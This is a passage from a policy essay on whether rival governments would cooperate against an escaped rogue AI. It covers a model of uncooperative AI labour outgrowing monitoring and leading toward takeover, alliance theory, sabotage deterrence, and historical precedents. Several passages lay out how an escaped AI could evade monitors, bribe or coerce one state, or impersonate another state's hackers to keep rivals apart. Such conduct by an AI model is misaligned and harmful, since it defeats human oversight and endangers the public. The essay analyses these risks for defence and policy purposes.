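The worked example covers a single moment and assumes a rogue AI of fixed size outside the defenders' data centres. A 2026 model by David Johnston of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, follows a related contest inside the data centres over time. It concerns the AI labour used to build new AI. Some of this labour is uncooperative, meaning it tends to make later systems harder to oversee or correct, and to pass that tendency on. The model tracks the uncooperative share, *u*. The cooperative share is *c* = 1 − *u*, and *p* is the ratio of human labour to AI labour.

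New uncooperative labour has two sources. Cooperative AI and people produce some by accident, at a leakage rate *k*, and existing uncooperative labour reproduces itself at a relative rate *g*. People and cooperative AI have also found and fixed a fraction *x* of the misbehaviour. With the central estimates filled in, the equations are:

*G* = *k* × (*c* + *p*) + *g* × *u*

*N* = (1 − *x*) × *G*

*T* = *c* + *p* + *g* × *u* − 0.7 × *x* × *G*

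change in *u* = 1.75 × (*N* ÷ *T* − *u*)

*G* is the uncooperative labour that would appear without any fixes, *N* is what remains after the fixes, and *T* is all new labour. The 0.7 is the share of intercepted work that fixes destroy, and the rest becomes cooperative. The 1.75 sets how fast new systems replace old ones. Johnston sets *k* at 6.2% and *g* at 1, which gives neither kind of labour an advantage in reproducing itself. He measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar, so the speed of AI progress doesn't affect the result. As AI labour grows, *p* shrinks towards zero.

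The fixed fraction *x* comes from a second contest, between monitoring and evasion. Let *B* be misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed, *S* what they have fixed, and *E* what stays hidden. In rounded central values:

*x* = *S* ÷ (*B* + *S* + *E*)

change in *B* = (*c* + *p*) ÷ *T* − 1.27 × *B* − *B*

change in *S* = 1.27 × *B* − *S*

change in *E* = 1 + 2 × *u* ÷ *T* − *E*

Cooperative AI and people document misbehaviour, then fix it at a rate of 1.27. Hidden misbehaviour grows even without deliberate evasion, because larger and more automated systems are harder to monitor. Uncooperative labour adds to it. Johnston assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as productive at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring.

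The model starts with *u* at 5%, because developers' own tests suggest that AI systems misbehave about 2.5% of the time and Johnston guesses that those tests catch half of the misbehaviour. On the central path, *u* rises to about 25% and stays there. At that level, *G* is 0.75 × 0.062 + 0.25, or about 0.30. Fixes remove about 19% of it, which leaves 0.24, and total new labour is 0.96. Since 0.24 ÷ 0.96 is 0.25, the next generation has the same uncooperative share as the last.

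Johnston calls any share above 10% high risk, though he describes this threshold as somewhat arbitrary. When he ran the model many times with random values for the seven most uncertain parameters, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of runs. Letting leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate over time reduced that to 20–29% of runs. About three times as much monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast, would bring the share on the central path under 10%. Faster fixing alone could not bring it much below 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not found. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter account of the model, adds that small changes in the other direction end in a full takeover.

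These results depend heavily on the assumption that all of today's misbehaviour reproduces itself. Almost none of it does yet, though Johnston expects that to change as AI does more of the work. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end at around 1.5%. The 25% is therefore better read as a warning about what could happen than as a forecast.

Even so, the model exposes a gap in the compute-ratio argument. If the uncooperative share of labour rises from 5% to 25%, the ratio of cooperative to uncooperative labour falls from 19:1 to 3:1. This could happen entirely on chips that lawful companies own, while the legitimate share of compute stayed above 99%.

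The model contains no states or blocs. All cooperative labour forms a single team, and whatever one part of the team learns about misbehaviour protects the whole. The model also holds policy fixed, and Johnston regards it as reliable only while cooperative labour is much larger than uncooperative labour. It therefore doesn't estimate how much harm rivalry does, but its equations suggest how the harm might arise. With monitoring at half the central level, there is no plateau, and *u* keeps rising until nearly all AI labour is uncooperative. If American and Chinese developers stopped learning from each other's safety research, each would have less monitoring than the single team in the model. How much less would depend on how much they learn from each other now, which the model does not cover.

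### What a ratio leaves out

H100-equivalents measure chips, not the models that run on them. If the rogue AI's model did twice as much useful work per chip as the defenders' models, every ratio in the example would halve. There could also be a difference that no multiplier captures, because a weaker model may never find a flaw that a stronger one finds at once, however many copies are looking. H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure of the chips themselves. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. Defenders with the newest chips may therefore be stronger than their H100-equivalents suggest, and a rogue AI renting older chips may be weaker.

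The formula also ignores timing, because it treats all committed compute as if it were at work from the start. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of attacks that take minutes instead of weeks and succeed before human defenders can respond. If 0.1% of the rest of the world's compute were on defence when such an attack began, that would be 18,980 H100-equivalents, fewer than the rogue AI's 20,000. The 5% that governments mobilised two weeks later would face a rogue AI that might have grown stronger by then.

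Compute may not decide the outcome. A data centre can produce a software patch in minutes, but a hospital may need weeks to install it. More chips could help design a vaccine but would not manufacture or deliver it. The outcome might instead depend on whether someone cuts the power to the right building, which takes very little compute but requires another country's consent if the building is there.

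## Theory: when rivals facing a common threat join forces

Whether another government would give that consent depends on what it expects to gain and risk by helping. Economists and political scientists have modelled such choices since the 1960s, mainly for armies and alliances. Nobody has tested the models on a rogue AI, but they show when rivals would have good reason to help each other and why a common enemy may not be enough.

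### Why allies provide too little shared defence

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked why NATO's members kept failing to provide the number of divisions they had themselves declared necessary. They treated defence as a collective good, which benefits everybody who shares the goal, including those who pay nothing. Each member ignores the benefit to its allies and buys defence only until the value to itself of an extra unit, *v*, has fallen to the unit's cost, *c*. The alliance as a whole would do best to continue until the sum of all the members' *v*s has fallen to *c*.

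Suppose it costs $28 million to divert a block of compute from other work to defence. The first block is worth $60 million to the United States and each further block is worth $10 million less than the one before, while China values every block half as much. The United States buys four blocks, because the fifth is worth only $20 million to it. China would buy one block if it were alone, but it benefits from the four American blocks for free, and a fifth is worth only $10 million to it. So neither country buys the fifth block, although it is worth $30 million to the two together. If they agreed that the United States would pay two-thirds of the cost of each block and China one-third, both would want the fifth.

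The larger member also carries more than its share in this example, and Olson and Zeckhauser found the same tendency in NATO. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the 14 members they compared, the rank correlation between size of economy and share spent on defence was 0.49. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%. It had its own reason to arm, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

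The theory allows for more effort in two situations. First, in all-out war, a country may value defence so highly that it does not cut back when an ally does more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while the United States mobilised. Second, allies that distrust each other maintain larger forces in case they quarrel later, and those forces also strengthen the alliance. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that a suspicious alliance may still "work reasonably well", though with poorer coordination.

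That conclusion applies only partly to AI. The calculations above assumed that any compute Washington reserves against China is lost to the common defence. That is true if Washington uses the compute to prepare attacks on Chinese networks, but not if it repairs networks against Chinese spies, because those repairs would also keep out a rogue AI.

### When the weakest or the best effort decides

Adding contributions together is only one way to combine individual efforts. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for everybody, as when several towns each maintain a stretch of the same dyke. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared the three rules in experiments where players chose one after another. As they expected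 from theory, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, contributors have a strong reason to do their part because they know nobody else can make up for their failure.

Denying chips to a rogue AI is close to a weakest-link problem. If American cloud companies check every customer's identity and Chinese ones don't, the AI can rent in China, and tightening the American checks further achieves very little. The problem isn't purely weakest-link, because an AI confined to one lax country can reach fewer chips than one that can rent anywhere. But in the worked example, losing a fifth of China's chips to the AI cut the rest of the world's ratio from 949 to 86, so one weak link can undo most of the advantage. The experiments suggest that both governments would have reason to deny the AI chips, provided each believes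 the AI threatens its own country too.

Finding a countermeasure is a best-shot problem. If one laboratory discovers how to recognise the AI's network traffic, the method becomes a collective good only once it is public, because every country can then use it. The American bloc has far more compute and would probably succeed first, so China might rationally wait. China's own search would still be worthwhile if its researchers tried ideas that the Americans had missed, or if Beijing doubted that Washington would share the answer.

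Routine cyber defence is the task where the two countries' compute comes closest to adding up. When American and Chinese data centres divide a list of software flaws, each repair by either side leaves one fewer to fix. The compute-ratio argument assumes that all defence works this way. In the other two tasks, China's contribution can matter much more or much less than its 5% share of the world's chips suggests. Screening its cloud customers takes little compute but could determine whether the AI has anywhere to run. A Chinese search for a countermeasure might use a great deal of compute and add nothing to what the Americans find.

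### The stag hunt and the security dilemma

Two governments that would both gain from a joint defence can still fail to start one. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained this with a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and everyone eats well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will stay only if he expects the others to stay. If he voices doubts about them, they have more reason to expect him to leave, and so more reason to leave themselves.

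Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma, because each side does best by defecting while the other cooperates. If the game is played only once, both defect even though both would be better off cooperating. According to Jervis, the most important factor in practice is how much a state loses if it cooperates and its rival defects. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a single betrayal could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger.

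Jervis listed difficulties that real governments face and the hunters do not. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a government that is friendly today may not be friendly next year. Another difficulty is the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could threaten German colonies and trade. Similarly, compute that can be used to hunt a rogue AI through foreign servers can also be used to search those servers for military secrets. A government that sees its rival preparing for such a hunt may not be able to tell which purpose the rival has in mind.

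AI makes the dilemma harder to escape because its capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise and that two rivals could reach opposite conclusions about which is stronger. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. In a joint defence, the same uncertainty would make it hard for either side to verify that the other was using its best models.

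*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of how states deal with one another, and that the security dilemma need not have the consequences often inferred from it. Governments can talk, carry out inspections and revise their decisions, while players in the simplest version of each game choose once, without communicating. The games are still useful for distinguishing the reasons a government might hold back.

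### A two-government game

A government has reason to commit compute to a joint defence if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *E*,

where *p* is the probability that the threat is real, *d* is how much its commitment lowers the chance of disaster if the threat is real, *L* is the loss in a disaster, and *E* is the cost of exposing itself to its rival. Exposure includes revealing where its networks are weak and falling behind in the work that it interrupts.

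The following numbers are invented. Let *L* be 1,000 and *E* be 100, for both governments. If the threat is real, the chance of disaster is 40% when neither commits, 35% when one does and 10% when both do. Most of the benefit therefore comes from acting together, as it would in a task close to a weakest-link problem. If both governments are certain that the threat is real, each faces these expected costs:

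| | Rival commits | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Government commits** | 200 | 450 |
| **Government holds back** | 350 | 400 |

This is a stag hunt, in which both governments prefer to commit together but neither wants to commit alone. Each loses less by committing if its rival commits (200 against 350), and less by holding back if its rival holds back (400 against 450).

Doubt about the threat can stop a government from committing. If the threat is real, committing alongside the rival lowers the chance of disaster by 25 percentage points, so committing is worth 250 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the threat is real. Once *p* falls below 40%, this is less than the 100 that the government loses through exposure, and it holds back even if it is sure that its rival will commit. Between about 33% and 40%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments would be better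 off if both committed, but each prefers to hold back while the other commits. Below about 33%, they are better off if neither commits.

Suspicion of the rival has a separate effect. If the rival commits with probability *q*, a government's own commitment lowers the chance of disaster by an average of 5 + 20*q* percentage points. The table shows how large *q* has to be before committing is worthwhile, for exposure costs of 100 and 40.

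| Probability that the threat is real | Trust needed, exposure cost 100 | Trust needed, exposure cost 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | None |
| 80% | 37.5% | None |
| 60% | 58% | 8% |
| 50% | 75% | 15% |
| 40% | 100% | 25% |
| 30% | Never worthwhile | 42% |

The less sure a government is that the threat is real, the more confidence it needs in its rival. A government that gives the threat even odds needs three times as much confidence as one that is certain of the threat. Distrust can also increase doubt about the threat, because much of the early evidence about a rogue AI could come from the rival. If Washington reports an escape, Beijing may suspect a disguised American attack, and the less it trusts Washington, the less the report raises *p*, its estimate of the probability that the threat is real.

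In this example, reducing exposure helps more than building trust. At even odds, cutting the exposure loss from 100 to 40 lowers the trust needed from 75% to 15%. Jervis recommends inspection and splitting a large transaction into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. For example, the two governments could exchange repaired software flaws one at a time instead of handing over a full list of those still open to attack.

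The two states' exposure costs need not be equal. China has less compute and might consider itself more exposed, with an exposure cost of, say, 140. At even odds, joining the United States is then worth at most 125 to Beijing, so it holds back. Washington can work this out. Its own exposure cost is still 100, but committing alone is worth only 25 to it, so it holds back too. A joint defence would have lowered the total expected cost from 200 to 150 for Washington and from 200 to 190 for Beijing.

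The result also depends on the type of task. If the United States could find a countermeasure alone and would share it, a Chinese commitment would barely lower the chance of disaster, so Beijing could hold back even if it had no doubts or suspicions. Holding back would be harmless for this task but disastrous if Beijing reasoned the same way about screening its cloud customers.

### Which danger looks larger

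The game takes *p* and *E* as given, but a government has to compare the threats from the AI and its rival. In the 1980s the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states form alliances against the greatest threat, which need not be the strongest power. He judged threats by overall strength, nearness, ability to attack, and apparent intentions. A rival state with nuclear weapons and a history of hostile statements is threatening by most of these measures. A newly escaped AI has little strength and no territory, and its intentions may be unknown.

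If Walt is right, rival states would join forces only once each saw the AI as a greater threat than its rival. By then the AI would probably have grown. The ratio of lawful compute to rogue compute is highest in the first days after an escape, when governments have the least reason to set their rivalry aside.

Even two governments that agree about the danger may worry about who gains more from fighting it. A state, according to Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, worries about its position relative to others as well as about its own gains. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco wrote that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if it thinks that its partners are gaining more, even if it would gain a great deal itself. The idea can be written as

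*U* = *V* − *k* × (*W* − *V*),

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much the state minds the gap. In the game with a certain threat, moving from no defence to a joint one saves each government 200, so there is no gap to mind. But suppose that the Americans also learn a great deal about Chinese networks, so that Washington gains 250 and Beijing 150. Beijing's *U* is then 150 − 100*k*, and it refuses if *k* is above 1.5.

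Robert Powell, another political scientist, replied that the size of *k* should not be taken for granted. In his model, states care about unequal gains when a rival could use its extra gains to attack them, and care much less when war is too costly to be worthwhile. Nuclear weapons should therefore make the United States and China worry less about unequal gains. A cyber advantage would still worry them, because a government can use it for spying and sabotage without going to war. Later work in the dispute also found that relative gains obstruct cooperation most when there are only two competitors, and less as the number grows. AI compute is close to the two-competitor case, because so much of it is in two blocs.

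### How a third party could keep two rivals apart

A state that fears a coalition can try to split it. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, calls this a wedge strategy. He argues that it works best when the divider makes concessions to one potential opponent to isolate another. His examples include Germany's accommodation of the Soviet Union in 1939. His later book, *The Power to Divide* (2022), adds that the divider's offers must be credible.

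Recent attempts to divide allies have a poor record. Researchers at CNA (2022), an American research organisation, examined six Russian and Chinese efforts between 2013 and 2021 to separate American allies from the United States or from each other. They found one clear success, Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from the rest of NATO. Chinese pressure on Australia backfired and pushed it closer to the United States. But these efforts targeted existing alliances. Keeping the United States and China apart should be much easier, since it would only require preserving an existing rivalry.

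Crawford advises anyone trying to divide opponents to ask how much it matters which side the target takes, whether they can offer more than the other side on the issue the target cares about most, and whether a more modest goal would be enough. A rogue AI trying to win over Beijing would need to offer something Beijing could not easily get elsewhere, such as access to American military networks or a copy of a stolen American model. It would also need to reach officials with the authority to accept, and to deliver soon enough to matter. CNA found that the ability to provide what the target most wants, which it calls reward power, was critical to the outcome in its six cases.

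An escaped AI would find it harder to make a credible offer because, unlike a human government, it can't offer a treaty and has no reputation to lose. Officials would also have to assume that any software it handed over might contain a trap. The AI could reduce this problem by offering information that Beijing could check for itself, such as a working password. It could also ask only for neutrality, such as a week's delay to an investigation.

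Izumikawa disputes Crawford's view that rewards generally work better than coercion, and argues that states trying to divide their opponents turn to coercion when they face a grave threat and have too little to offer. A rogue AI could threaten to shut down a country's power grid if its government helped the other side. As in Australia's case, this might convince the target that the AI was the greater danger and push the rivals together.

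A rogue AI could also use deception to discourage rivals from cooperating, without offering rewards or making threats. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods of attack. A rogue AI that attacked an American data centre with tools resembling those of Chinese intelligence would lower *q* in Washington. It would not have to fool investigators for long, because governments that wait for certainty before cooperating could lose the early days, when the AI is easiest to stop.

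### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing AI rivalry would have rival states prepare to attack each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a country close to building superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Its rivals have reason to stop the project, because the country may lose control of the AI or use it to dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to be able to stop it, because large data centres are hard to hide or protect, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

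A state would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and then secretly corrupting a rival's training runs or making its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then bomb the data centres, and finally move to wider hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other in advance what would provoke each step, and to place data centres far from cities. They also suggest inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site complied with agreed limits, and off-switches that several states would control jointly.

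The second part of the strategy is cooperative, because all states have an interest in keeping advanced chips from terrorists and small pariah states, which the paper calls rogue actors. It compares chips to enriched uranium and proposes licences for every sale, inspections, and chips that can report their location and disable themselves in the wrong country. The paper does not include escaped AI systems among its rogue actors, but the records these measures produce would also help governments find chips that such a system had bought or rented. As with screening cloud customers, success would depend largely on the country with the worst records.

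Hendrycks and colleagues are much less optimistic about an escaped AI than the compute-ratio argument is. They warn that people may be unable to regain control once even one powerful system escapes, so their strategy is mostly aimed at preventing escape.

The main objection to MAIM is that sabotage may not stop a determined state. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, an American non-profit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues that developers would notice damage to a training run and restart from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a state believes that superintelligence will decide its survival, a delay is unlikely to deter it. Wildeford and Delaney add that the threat of retaliation might deter the saboteur instead. The United States said in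 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage would be useful even if it only slowed a project. It would force the rival to spend money on protection and would signal that worse could follow. If the rival pressed on behind stronger defences, other states would know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it concedes much of the objection, since only the dangerous steps at the top of the ladder can stop a state that ignores every warning.

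Critics also doubt that governments could agree on where to draw the line. AI improves gradually, and no single event marks the arrival of superintelligence the way a launch marks the start of a missile attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing it at AI systems that do AI research without human involvement. MIRI considers this too late, because such systems might improve faster than foreign spies could report. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that deterrence can work with vague limits, as it does for attacks on the American power grid.

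The dispute over attribution bears most directly on joint defence. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a state should punish when a swarm of AI agents with no clear operator attacks it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by disabling a dangerous project in advance and does not require identifying an attacker afterwards. That may be enough for deterrence, but it would not help two governments decide whether to fight together, because each would have to know whether the attack came from the AI or from the other government.

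### What readiness for sabotage does to joint defence

Preparing to sabotage each other's data centres would give both governments some of what they need against a rogue AI. Each would know where the other's large data centres were and have tools for disabling any that an AI took over. If they had already agreed which attacks counted as limited, one could shut down a data centre in the other's territory with less risk of starting a war. A joint off-switch would be better, because neither side would have to break in.

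Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid fortifying their data centres, so that each remains vulnerable to the other. A rogue AI could exploit some of the same weaknesses. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. Governments may therefore have to choose between securing data centres against a rogue AI and keeping deterrence stable.

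Sabotage tools could also become the rogue AI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that the wish to deter enemies pushes states to deploy autonomous hacking agents before fully testing them. Some of these agents might be built to retaliate even if they were cut off from their government. If one escaped control, it would already have military hacking skills, and a rival government would probably mistake its attack for an ordinary one by the state that built it.

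MAIM's most serious drawback may be that it discourages governments from admitting that one of their laboratories has lost control of an AI. Under MAIM, a loss of control is one of the events that justify attacking a rival's data centres. Admitting it would therefore invite sabotage, so the government would have a reason to try to solve the problem alone. Its rival would find out late, from spies or from damage to its own networks, and would have more reason to doubt any explanation that followed. An incident channel could shorten the delay only if the government using it expected help, or at least restraint, in return.

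## Historical cases: rivals facing a common enemy

Five historical cases of rivals facing a common enemy resemble parts of the AI problem: two wartime partnerships, the pair of air campaigns over Syria, and two contests with malicious software. These cases are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often rivals cooperate. They do show how clear the threat was, what the rivals shared and withheld, whether they fought each other in the meantime, and what ended the arrangement.

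### Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan

By 1936 China's Nationalist government, led by Chiang Kai-shek, had been fighting the Communists for nine years. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and was pressing into northern China, but Chiang wanted to defeat the Communists first. Two of his own generals disagreed, and on 12 December 1936 they took him prisoner in Xi'an. He went free about two weeks later, after accepting a truce with the Communists that the Japanese threat alone had not persuaded him to make.

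Japan's full-scale invasion in July 1937 removed any doubt about the threat. Under an alliance known as the Second United Front, the Communists placed their troops under the government's nominal command. These became the Eighth Route Army, with about 45,000 troops, and the New Fourth Army, with about 10,000. The government paid and supplied some of them, and the two sides coordinated a few early battles in the north. But the Communists kept their own commanders and territory, and in practice the alliance was closer to a non-aggression pact.

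By 1939 the Chinese Nationalists and Communists were fighting each other over territory and recruits behind Japanese lines, and Nationalist troops were blockading the main Communist base around Yan'an. Estimates of the blockading force range from about 200,000 to 500,000. Even the low figure is more than three times the official strength of the two Communist armies in 1937, and none of the blockading troops were fighting Japan. Similarly, in the calculations about AI compute, guarding against a rival took more from the common defence than the rival could have added.

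In late 1940 the Nationalist government ordered the Communist forces to move north. In January 1941 about 80,000 Nationalist troops surrounded 9,000 soldiers of the Communist New Fourth Army in Anhui province. After six days of fighting, about 7,000 of the 9,000 were dead, captured or missing, and the Nationalists had lost more than 2,000. The government declared the New Fourth Army dissolved and stopped paying the Communists. They rebuilt the army without permission.

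This happened while Japan held most of China's large coastal cities, so a clear threat was not enough to make the two sides cooperate. Chiang told an American journalist that the Japanese were a disease of the skin and the Communists a disease of the heart. Still, the common enemy had some effect. Neither side formally ended the alliance or made a separate peace with Japan, and full civil war did not return until 1946, the year after Japan surrendered. By then the Communists claimed about 900,000 regular troops. They won in 1949, so Chiang had been right that they were gaining more from the war with Japan than he was.

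### The United States and the Soviet Union against Germany

From August 1939 the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany and supplied it with grain and oil. In the spring of 1941 the United States and Britain both warned the Soviet Union that Germany was preparing to attack. Stalin distrusted both governments. He suspected that the British wanted to drag him into their war, and he left his forces unready. Only the German invasion on 22 June 1941 convinced him that the warnings were accurate. A state could likewise dismiss a rival's accurate warning sent through the incident channel.

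The United States responded quickly by diplomatic standards. The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 allowed the president to supply any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. Roosevelt extended it to the Soviet Union in November 1941, a month before the United States entered the war. By 1945 the Soviet Union had received about $11 billion of the roughly $50 billion in Lend-Lease aid, including about 400,000 trucks and jeeps and more than 4 million tons of food. The United States also sent about 5,000 P-39 fighters, of which 4,719 arrived, and about 2,400 of the newer P-63.

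Between August 1941 and May 1945, the Allies sent about 1,400 merchant ships to the Soviet Union in 78 Arctic convoys, losing 85 merchant ships and 16 warships. Roughly half of the supplies crossed the Pacific instead, in ships flying the Soviet flag. Japan was at war with the United States but neutral towards the Soviet Union, so it let these ships pass as long as they carried no weapons. The Soviet Union fought Germany alongside the United States but did not join the war against Japan until August 1945.

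How much the aid mattered is disputed. A Soviet account published after the war put it at about 4% of Soviet production. Many Western historians think this understates its value, because Soviet industry could not produce enough trucks, food and railway equipment while it was making tanks and guns. Both views can be right, since a contribution of 4% may be decisive if it fills a gap. This is a reason not to dismiss China's 5% of the world's AI chips on size alone.

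The partners shared goods much more readily than information or bases. General John Deane, who led the American military mission in Moscow, complained that Soviet officials told him little about their operations. In June 1944 American bombers began using airfields in Soviet Ukraine, and within three weeks a German night raid destroyed more than 40 of the bombers on the ground. That August Stalin refused to let Allied aircraft use Soviet bases to supply the Polish uprising in Warsaw, because he did not want the Polish resistance to govern after the war.

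The United States withheld the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union. It shared the work with Britain under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which each promised not to inform any other country without the other's consent. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin already knew about the project from spies, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. The United States also refused to supply its most advanced bomber, the B-29, but Soviet engineers copied it from three that had made emergency landings in Siberia in 1944.

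Repaired software and warnings are comparable to the trucks and food that the United States sent the Soviet Union during the Second World War, and the weights of the best AI models are comparable to the atomic bomb. The Soviet case suggests that a government facing a very serious common threat will still refuse to hand over the weights, and that its rival will use the emergency to try to take them.

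Even close partners needed an arrangement to keep their forces apart. The United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war with each other, but their forces did clash by accident. On 7 November 1944, American fighters attacked a Soviet column near Niš in Yugoslavia after mistaking it for a German one, and killed a Soviet corps commander. Soviet fighters then engaged them, and both sides lost aircraft.

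Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. Four days later American officials cut Lend-Lease shipments to the Soviet Union so abruptly that some ships turned back at sea. Washington partly reversed the decision because it still wanted Soviet help against Japan, and ended the programme after Japan surrendered.

### The United States and Russia against Islamic State

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, was an enemy of both the United States and Russia. An American-led coalition began bombing it in Syria in September 2014. Russia began its own air campaign a year later, mainly to save the government of Bashar al-Assad, which the United States wanted replaced. The United States and Russia both took Islamic State seriously, but neither feared for its own survival, and they supported opposite sides in the Syrian civil war.

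The United States and Russia began by trying to avoid accidental clashes between their aircraft over Syria. On 20 October 2015 they signed a memorandum on air safety that set rules of conduct for aircrews, named radio frequencies and established a communication line on the ground. The Pentagon stressed that the memorandum did not provide for sharing intelligence or targets, or create any zones of cooperation (Ferdinando, 2015, *US, Russia sign memorandum on air safety in Syria*).

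In 2016 the two governments tried to go further. A July draft, *Terms of Reference for the Joint Implementation Group* (2016), proposed a joint office near Amman, Jordan. The main target was the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, whose fighters were often close to rebels that Washington supported. Each side would choose and check targets through its own procedures, and the two would then compare results. They would strike only the Nusra targets that both had accepted in advance, except for imminent threats, and would tell each other their final plans at least a day ahead. Attacks on Islamic State would mostly be separate but synchronised.

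Under the draft, the United States and Russia would pool their efforts cautiously, keeping separate national headquarters and sharing only parts of their planning through the joint office. In return for American help against the Nusra Front, Russia would keep Syria's air force out of agreed areas. The draft allowed for fully integrated operations later if both governments wanted them.

Both the July draft and the final agreement of 9 September 2016 required at least seven days of truce before the joint centre could open. The September text, which the Associated Press's *AP EXCLUSIVE* (2016) printed in full, also required that aid be able to reach the city of Aleppo. Either side could withdraw if it believed the other had not kept to the terms. The truce began on the evening of 12 September.

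On 17 September 2016, coalition aircraft bombed what they took to be an Islamic State position near Deir ez-Zor. U.S. Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) concluded that the strike probably hit forces aligned with the Syrian government. Analysts had labelled the men as Islamic State early on and interpreted later evidence to fit that label. One analyst had typed into a chat room that the force couldn't be Islamic State, according to Dawn's *Big blunders behind botched US-led strike in Syria in September*.

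Russian officers called the safety line to report the mistake, but their usual American contact was not there. They waited 27 minutes for him before passing on the message, and 15 of the strikes took place during the wait. The coalition stopped as soon as it received the message. A delay that long could matter much more against software that acts in minutes.

The truce collapsed within days. On 3 October Washington suspended its contacts with Moscow over Syria and recalled the staff it had sent to set up the joint centre, as PBS's *State Department suspends contacts with Russia over Syria* (2016) reported. The centre never opened. But both sides kept the air-safety channel, according to WTKR's *US suspends talks with Russia over Syria* (2016).

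The channel between American and Russian forces in Syria survived worse crises. Russia announced it was suspending cooperation in April 2017, after the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase, and again in June, after an American aircraft shot down a Syrian fighter-bomber. American officers said after the second announcement that the channel was still in use. In February 2018 a force that included hundreds of Russian mercenaries attacked a position held by American troops and their Syrian partners. The Washington Free Beacon (2018) reported that the defence secretary, James Mattis, testified that he ordered the force destroyed after Russian commanders said the attackers were not their people.

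Mattis's account shows one way a line could help against a rogue AI. If Beijing told Washington that an AI attacking American networks was not Chinese, Washington could destroy it with less fear of starting a war. The denial could work even if it were not entirely honest. Many of the attackers in 2018 were Russians, but once Moscow had disowned them, it had little reason to retaliate.

### The Conficker worm

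The closest precedent for rivals acting together against self-copying software is the response to Conficker, which involved companies more than governments. Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, but many users had not yet installed the patch. At one research institute's monitoring station, attempted infections rose overnight from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000.

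The infected computers formed a botnet, a network that one operator can control remotely. Every day, each computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses and tried them all to get instructions. The author needed to register only one of these addresses to control the whole network. The defenders worked out how the list was generated and set out to register or block all 250 before the author could.

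They could overcome it because a few organisations, called registries, control the supply of addresses. One registry runs .com and another runs China's .cn. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, waived its fees. An earlier attempt to block another botnet this way had failed after about two weeks, when the one company doing the work ran short of money.

Most public information about the effort comes from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security. The report relies largely on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who also commented on a draft, so its favourable judgement is partly the members' own. The group took shape at a conference in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February 2009. It included competing security companies, such as Russia's Kaspersky, as well as academics, Microsoft and the main registries.

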